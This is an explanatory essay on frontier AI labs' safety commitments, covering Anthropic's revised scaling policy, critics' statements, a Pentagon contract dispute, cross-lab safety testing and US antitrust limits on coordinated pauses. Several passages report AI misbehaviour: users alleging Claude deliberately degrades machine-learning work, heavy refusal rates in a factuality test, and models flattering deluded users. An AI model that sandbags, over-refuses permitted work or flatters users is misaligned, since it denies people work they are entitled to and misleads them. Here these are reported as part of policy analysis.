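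All three rest on an argument about collective action. If one lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lab in Gan's model reasons similarly, because slowing down alone reduces the danger only modestly. This is also a large concession from the company that argued for a race to the top, since the company accepts that setting a good example will not be enough for the most burdensome precautions.

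The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The stricter measures, such as security against theft by states, are now recommendations for everyone, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says of them that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

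| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, and no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
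| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third promise puts the race to the top in writing, but only for safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival. None of the three promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that most worries people. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

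In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund opposed the change at first but came to see it as the best of three poor options. The other two were to keep the promise of strict safeguards and fall behind, or to keep it and later use the escape clause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger costly measures or a pause.

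Anthropic has replaced the promise with published safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund value these reports but note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index thought that three other leading labs had weakened theirs, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

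Others were harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. The escape clause had always made the promise to pause conditional, but as Williams and Freund say, Anthropic let people believe it was binding. That matters because customers and employees can reward a promise only if they know its terms.

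### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after weakening its pledges.

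The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whose index gives Anthropic the highest grade of any lab. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival lab xAI. People with such different aims presumably signed for different reasons, and the number of famous names does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The statement says that those competitors are in the same race, but it objects that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its business and political aims.

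That complaint is a version of Akerlof's problem. Customers who can't inspect a lab's safety have to rely on its reputation, which can stay good for some time after the lab's conduct changes. But the February change was public and Anthropic explained it at length, so the statement is unfair to describe the company as having weakened its pledges "quietly".

The spokesperson's comment to Nolan about the race to the top, published ten days after the statement, is the closest thing to a reply. The spokesperson said that Anthropic remains true to its vision but did not answer the individual charges. Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Both the 2025 objection and the new work therefore favour common standards.

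### What Anthropic's growth shows

Anthropic has succeeded commercially. Dubach puts its revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024, and an annual rate of about $10 billion by late 2025. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

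This supports the first half of the race-to-the-top argument by showing that a lab can spend heavily on safety and still become one of the most valuable companies in the world. It doesn't show that safety attracted the customers. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic also sold a popular coding tool, Claude Code, from early 2025. These explanations overlap with safety, since a bank may choose Claude partly because it expects fewer invented facts or leaks. But those benefits protect the customer, and the bank's purchase isn't evidence of demand for protection against biological weapons.

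The study of crash ratings in Texas could isolate the effect of a safety award because the award's criteria changed while the cars stayed the same. Anthropic's sales figures don't allow that comparison because the company changes its models, prices and policies every few months, often together. In Zou's survey, the more trusted assistant was not the more widely used one.

Some safeguards also cost Anthropic business. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who think Claude deliberately spoils their work on machine learning. One of them, Pietro Schirano, built a tool that sends such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when people use the model, but said that for Claude Fable 5.2 "we limited some AI research skills in training". Such limits might slow dangerous self-improvement,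 and might also make Claude less useful to competitors.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

A clearer test came in early 2026, when the US Defense Department, a large customer of Anthropic, tried to renegotiate its terms so that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose. The existing terms barred the department from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dubach recounts that Anthropic refused and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk". The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and the designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies that work for the military.

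The refusal put a defence contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic's finance chief estimated in court papers that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. This was one side's forecast in a lawsuit, and the company kept growing.

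On March 26 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its case over the label. Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations or worse treatment in government contracts.

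Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and some users publicly cancelled ChatGPT. The limits protect people under surveillance or near a battlefield, who are mostly not Anthropic's customers. This suggests that some people will choose a product because it protects outsiders, at least when switching is easy and news coverage explains the protection.

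But downloads of a free app are not revenue, and there seems to be no public count of how many paying customers Anthropic gained or lost over the dispute. The dispute also gave Claude an enormous amount of publicity, and some new users may simply have disliked the administration. The timing makes it less likely that people were rewarding Anthropic for safety in general, because the talks with the department collapsed on a Friday, three days after Anthropic had weakened its best-known safety promise by dropping its commitment to pause. More likely, people were responding to the refusal and had never heard of the promise.

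The dispute also shows how a differentiator can fail to protect anyone. The department could turn to another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal could not by itself keep AI out of surveillance or weapons. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits, but outsiders could not readily check how those limits worked. A law against the disputed uses would have bound every supplier and the department.

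### What labs share with each other

The main forum for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance and started a research fund with about $10 million, a tiny sum compared with its members' budgets. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and potentially dangerous new capabilities. Those six members do not include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that failed the July 2026 safety index.

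Sharing such information is in the members' interests. If criminals find a phrase that defeats one model's filter, they will try it on the others, and an attack using any model could make the public angry at the whole industry. A member loses little by passing on a warning, because knowing about the phrase first would not have won it any customers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. They turned off some of the external safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as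 well as Claude or better in many of the tests. Both labs' models sometimes flattered users who seemed deluded.

The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models without giving away their secrets, and each published unflattering findings about its own models. Williams and colleagues note that such work could help a lab judge a rival's model before invoking a competitor clause. But it would inform only part of that judgement, because the tests covered models already on sale and could not show how well either company guarded its weights. Weeks before the exercise, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests.

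Labs also publish many of their methods. Anthropic has described how its classifiers work and released a free tool called Petri, which uses AI to look for bad behaviour in other models. Google has released the code for SynthID Text, which marks AI-written text so that software can recognise it. Publishing brings these companies credit and helps them recruit, without revealing everything a rival would need to match their products.

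| Practice | What labs usually do | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and summaries of tests | Publish them | Cheap, good for reputation, and increasingly required by law |
| Tools for testing models | Publish many of them | Rivals' accidents hurt the whole industry, and the tools rarely improve a product directly |
| Warnings about attacks and weaknesses | Share some privately | Rivals face the same attackers, who could use a public warning |
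| Reliability, privacy and control over AI agents | Sell them | The customer benefits and may notice the difference |
| Exact settings of filters and details of security | Withhold them | Attackers and thieves could use them |
| Training methods that make models better behaved | Publish some, withhold the rest | They can also make a rival's model more useful |
| Delaying a model until it is safer | Promise it only under certain conditions, if at all | The lab loses sales, and rivals may carry on |

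Some practices belong in more than one row. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that people would pay for. A lab that finds the next such method will have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even if every model would be safer with it.

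A lab that withholds details of its security may be protecting an excellent system or concealing a weak one, and it can cite the table's reasons for secrecy in either case. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public risk reports but promises to show the full version to at least 200 employees and, for its most capable models, to outside reviewers who can publish their criticisms. Other labs could adopt this practice with little effort.

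Delay is the practice that fits worst with competition, because a competitor that copies it gives up sales too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing shows that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown in September. It would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, which would require a law or an agreement between competitors.

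## When antitrust law forbids a shared safety standard

Any agreement among American labs to slow down must comply with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on dealings between competitors. Congress passed the Act in 1890 to break up cartels, and Section 1 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

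Section 1 covers agreements, not decisions a firm makes by itself. A lab can choose on its own to hold back a model, even if its customers object. But if it does so because a rival promised to do the same, both labs risk liability. The Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for a manager. Customers can sue for three times what they lost.

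### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal once the plaintiff proves that it exists, and the firms cannot defend it by citing good intentions or good results. The rule covers a short list of practices that judges regard as almost always harmful, mainly fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Two labs that agreed to charge $30 a month for a subscription would break the law even if that price were low.

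Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality in a market where the firms have real power. The firms can answer that the agreement helps competition, for example by creating a product none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice between the two tests often decides the case.

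Courts sometimes apply the more lenient rule of reason even to a limit on output. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned a limit that American colleges had set on how many of their football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, and the colleges still lost. AI labs would struggle to use this exception, since they have built and sold models for years without any agreement on output.

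### The engineers' safety defence

The most important precedent for AI safety is a case about consulting engineers. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had picked an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design structures that endangered the public. People fear much the same race to the bottom among AI labs.

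The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978 without deciding whether the danger was real. Felstead recounts that the Court called it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition benefits buyers in safety as well as price, so any exception for a dangerous industry had to come from Congress. Under the rule of reason, firms may argue that their agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

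That still allows many safety standards. A common test that lets buyers tell good products from bad ones would solve the problem in Akerlof's used-car market and make competition work better. On those grounds, labs could defend a shared test of how often models invent facts. A shared safeguard against biological weapons is harder to defend, because most of the people it protects are not customers, and the argument that the public will be safer failed in 1978. The legal defence is therefore weakest for standards that prevent harm to third parties, which is the harm customers are least likely to pay labs to prevent.

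But labs need a defence only if a plaintiff can first show harm to competition. If several labs agreed to run the same weapons test on every new model, and each still set its own prices and release dates, the plaintiff might have trouble showing that harm.

### Floors and ceilings in the car industry

Carmakers have faced several antitrust cases over cooperation on pollution and recycling. These cases help distinguish a floor, the least each firm must do, from a ceiling, the most any firm may do.

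In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. Since 1955 the companies had shared their patents on these controls without charging each other. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install the equipment only on dates that suited them all and to restrict publicity about their research. If so, no company had much to gain by inventing a better device. In 1964, for example, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

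The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The companies admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. The decree barred the companies from agreeing to delay or limit pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents to others free of charge.

The braking pledge of 2016 also set a common date, September 2022, but it was a deadline, so carmakers could act sooner. Toyota reached the target years early and could advertise the fact. Under the alleged smog agreement, no carmaker would move before the others were ready, and the earliest date was the 1967 model year.

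The European Commission made a similar distinction in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, the two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills, and the amount of fluid an average car would use. According to the Commission, they did this to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to exceed that requirement. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

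This was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and the Commission did not need to show that any car broke an emissions law. An agreement can therefore be illegal even if every firm meets the official safety standard. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a common shape for the filler neck, quality standards for the fluid, and joint work on dosing software. These made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any car could clean its exhaust.

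In April 2025 the European Commission fined fifteen carmakers and the industry association ACEA about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Mercedes-Benz escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. From 2002 to 2017 the companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing scrapped cars, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new one contained. The Commission concluded that they wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, since that might have pushed the companies to do more than the law required. Ralph Nader claimed that General Motors pressed Ford in 1956 to stop advertising safety. If it did, its aim would have been similar.

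American courts do not have to follow European decisions, which rest on a different law. But the European cases and the 1969 decree were all directed against ceilings. Since 2023, under the Commission's guidelines, a common sustainability standard has been unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it meets several conditions, one of which is that every member stays free to adopt a higher standard. The guidelines were not written for AI safety, but an agreement between labs could easily include the same condition.

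An agreement on a minimum standard can still attract an antitrust investigation. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California to cut their new cars' emissions faster than the Trump administration's planned rules would require. The Justice Department investigated whether the four companies had illegally made an agreement with one another, rather than each agreeing separately with the state. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a career official in the department, later told Congress that the inquiry had begun the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department maintained that it had acted properly.

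The closed inquiry shows that firms can attract antitrust attention by doing more than the government of the day wants. It set no precedent, so it doesn't prove that shared minimum standards are lawful. But antitrust attention alone can end a voluntary standard. In 2023 most members of a climate alliance of insurers left within months, after state attorneys general questioned whether it broke antitrust law, although no court had ruled against it.

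### What labs can agree on

AI labs could cooperate in ways that range from testing each other's models to stopping development together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses most of the practices below. The risk levels are rough estimates, because no court has ruled on any of these practices among AI labs.

| Agreement between labs | Likely US antitrust risk | What would raise the risk |
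|---|---|---|
| Test each other's released models | Low | Discussing prices or future products along the way |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Learning when a rival will launch and what its model can do |
| Exchange warnings about attacks and incidents | Low | Using the exchange to coordinate business plans or shut out smaller rivals |
| Adopt a common test or minimum safeguard | Low to moderate | A promise not to exceed it, or terms that only the biggest labs can meet |
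| Limit what each lab says about its safety | High | Applying the limit to true claims that would help buyers choose |
| Pause development or release together | High, possibly illegal per se | Fixed dates and penalties for labs that carry on |

Labs already test one another's models and exchange warnings, so the law has not stopped all joint work. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exercise to public models partly because they feared regulators. The two labs also had a commercial reason, since sharing unreleased models would have shown each lab's product to its main rival before launch. An outside tester could reduce both problems by examining the unreleased models and passing on only the safety results.

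Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, is more worried about exchanges of information. She examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to the model Claude Mythos so they could find and fix security flaws in their own systems. The Justice Department holds that sharing information can by itself break the law, even if nobody fixes a price. Singh also points out that members such as Google and the security firm CrowdStrike could fix their products before smaller rivals could. If the members decided together whom to leave out, a court might call the exclusion an illegal boycott.

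That objection is weaker if Anthropic alone chose the members, because a company can normally decide whom to supply. Anthropic also couldn't have given everyone access without including the criminals it was worried about. Still, a group like this could admit every firm that meets a published security requirement, which would be much easier to defend than choosing members privately.

Common standards carry a similar danger. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had tried to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic, and the proposal to allow it failed by four votes. The Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law, partly because people with a commercial interest in the outcome had voted.

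Suppose the largest AI labs agreed that a responsible developer must be able to withdraw a model after release. This standard would protect the public if a model turned out to be dangerous, but it would also disqualify every company that publishes its weights for download, so the labs could use it to exclude competitors. A court would want to know who wrote the standard, whether the excluded companies had a say, and whether the evidence of danger supported it.

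### Why a pause is the hard case

A coordinated pause sets a minimum safety standard, because no lab may proceed until its model is safe enough. It also limits output, because the labs agree to stop developing or selling something, and antitrust law is mainly concerned with that limit.

The most developed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other labs, which pause work on similar models. The labs investigate the danger, find a way to reduce it, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three ways of organising this scheme.

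If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, the legal risk is low because the labs have no agreement. A formal contract between the labs is the riskiest option, since a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and refuse to hear any justification. The labs could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop its rivals from selling, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement between the labs.

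To make a pause work, labs need to commit themselves, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but these steps are also evidence against them in an antitrust case. In Case B of the two-lab example, a penalty could keep both labs to the baseline, but a contract containing that penalty would give a plaintiff proof of an agreement.

Under the rule of reason, the labs could at least defend the pause in court, but they would then face the 1978 ruling. Their best argument would probably be that a disaster could destroy public trust and shrink the market for everyone's AI, so a short pause protects competition in the long run, though a judge might not believe it. Felstead sees some merit in the claim that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses that respond to a failed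 test, but few company lawyers would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

Labs may be able to get some of the benefit of a shared standard without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs only need to be able to observe their rivals to show restraint, and American law generally lets a firm watch its competitors and follow them. Each lab could publish its test results and its rules for when it would stop, as Anthropic has partly done. But if one lab announces that it will pause if others do, and the others publicly accept, the exchange begins to look like an offer and an acceptance.

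### The dispute of 2026

At the start of 2026, the argument over AI and antitrust was a technical one. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, welcomed the inquiry. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

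A research institute at Anthropic then argued that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. It said Anthropic would expect to join a pause if other leading developers also paused in a way that everyone could verify. Felstead replied in June that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing an agreement to pause.

On July 23 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill containing an antitrust exemption. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it. Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they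 had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but the effort failed.

The issue became much more prominent on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the labs did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

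Republican officials criticized the idea of an exemption. On September 15, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing firms cooperate. He gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two Republican senators rejected the idea the same day, according to a Politico item reposted by Mark (2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Ted Cruz called the executives' position "lunacy" and told them to stop if they thought they were about to destroy the world. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude.

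Cruz is right that a single lab can stop without anyone's permission, but that doesn't answer the labs' argument that stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to a rival. Ferguson's suspicion is harder to dismiss, and it fits Leland's prediction about industries that write their own standards. A joint slowdown could also be profitable. Labs spend enormous sums to avoid falling behind, and if they all slowed down, they could keep selling their current models while spending less on the next ones. The warnings could still be sincere, since a measure can both protect the public and benefit the companies that propose it.

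On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say that the executives' statements on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

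The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made a definite agreement. Public support for the idea of slowing down falls short of a promise to delay a particular model, and courts usually require more than similar behaviour by rivals to find an agreement. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, which will be difficult while the labs keep releasing better models, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in November. The suit sensibly does not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, because the right to petition protects joint lobbying even when it would hurt competitors. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of a ruling, and the class is still only proposed.

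Even a weak case can worry a lab because the damages could be so large. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 million people pay $20 a month and a jury finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions 5% less valuable for a year. Each person has lost $12. Together they have lost $240 million, which the law triples to $720 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount.

Signatories to the White House accord of September 29 agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord did not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that said federal officials had encouraged their joint scheme to raise prices, because officials cannot grant an immunity that Congress has not authorised. The president's approval would make a federal prosecution over the meetings unlikely for now, but subscribers, state attorneys general or the next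 administration could still bring a case.

The accord also did not win the companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for broad protection that would let them slow down together. A "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away, so this is the same charge Ferguson made. Opposition has also come from the left. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

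### Ways to make cooperation lawful

There are at least five ways to reduce the legal risk, and they differ most in whether they stop private lawsuits and whether they would cover a pause.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Protection from private suits | Would it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidance | Justice Department and FTC | None directly, though it may influence judges | It could explain when a pause would get the rule of reason |
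| Business review letter | Justice Department, if labs ask | None directly | Only if the department accepts the specific plan |
| Amended research-venture law | Congress | Partial, with single instead of triple damages | Only if Congress changes the current exclusion |
| Exemption | Congress | Full, if the labs prove that they qualify | Yes, under the Banks-Schiff bill |
| Mandate | Congress | Full, for whatever the law requires | Yes, including for labs that would not have agreed |

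Guidance is the easiest remedy to adopt, since the agencies need no new law and have already asked for ideas. They could say that they will judge joint testing, warnings about attacks and open minimum standards under the rule of reason, and give examples of conduct that would be illegal. Firms would still have to apply the examples to their own plans, and a new administration could withdraw the guidance, as the last administration did with earlier guidance in 2024.

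Companies can get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. Singh thinks this would suit Project Glasswing, because the department could examine how long the exclusive access lasts and whether members use the model only for security. The process can be quick. During the Covid pandemic, the department promised answers within a week for some projects, and it cleared joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicines. A favorable letter makes later action much less likely but does not rule it out. Labs that believe antitrust law is holding them back could request a letter now, at least for testing and incident sharing.

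The research-venture law is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 because it feared that antitrust suits were holding back American technology. Courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Felstead thinks well-designed safety research could already qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and when the process is open, temporary and subject to review.

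The antitrust exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes beyond the information sharing and coordinated defences described in its sponsors' announcement. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce listed risks, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a dangerous way. That would cover most versions of a coordinated pause.

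Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before such a delay, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay, but would have to show that it would probably increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

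These conditions are serious, but the bill has weaknesses. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know that companies had agreed to a delay. The bill sets no time limit on delays. Although the sponsors say it prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, the clause that names those practices applies only to information sharing. Companies that used a delay to divide a market would probably fail the test of purpose, but Congress could easily extend the clause to cover delays. It could also require companies to publish a summary of each notice and renew the notice every few months.

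Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though the most common view was that guidance would still help. The panel came from across the political spectrum. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned against letting agencies trade competition for other benefits, since that might violate the 1978 ruling and lead advocates of every other social cause to ask for the same treatment. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and gives no vote counts, so the poll cannot measure the profession's view.

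Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. The labs' record supports this for testing and warnings. It is hard to know how much cooperation the law has prevented, because a company that would rather not cooperate can cite antitrust risk as its reason. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no lab stopped. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow, a problem that an exemption alone would not have solved.

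Guidance and review letters are probably enough for cooperation that leaves each lab free to release what it likes. They could also cover a minimum safeguard, provided that every lab is able to meet it and free to exceed it. They are not enough for a pause, because the labs would still face private lawsuits over what looks like a limit on output. Congress would have to either permit labs to agree to a pause or require one.

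An exemption would allow labs to pause together but would not require it, so the labs with the most to gain from continuing could stay out, and members could leave. Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. If Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a dangerous threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Amodei proposed legislation of that general kind in November, but Congress would have to settle questions that the labs have not, such as where to set the threshold and who decides whether a model has crossed it.

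## The case for and against mandated AI safety baselines

Laws in California and the European Union already bind frontier labs, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. All three mostly require labs to write and follow safety plans, and rarely specify how safe a model must be. The current debate is about whether governments should set that standard, and who would gain if they did.

### What labs already have to do

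California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. The EU's AI Act is a much broader law with a chapter on general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. All three laws use the number of calculations ("operations") used to train a model to decide which models they cover.

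| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Over 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Under the code, follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office |
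| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) |
| Required level of safety | None | None | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but no figure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

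California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must describe its plan for managing these risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and explain any important change to the plan within 30 days. But the developer chooses what the plan contains. Suppose one lab promises to hold back any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, while another promises only to consider appropriate measures. If both release such a model, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't.

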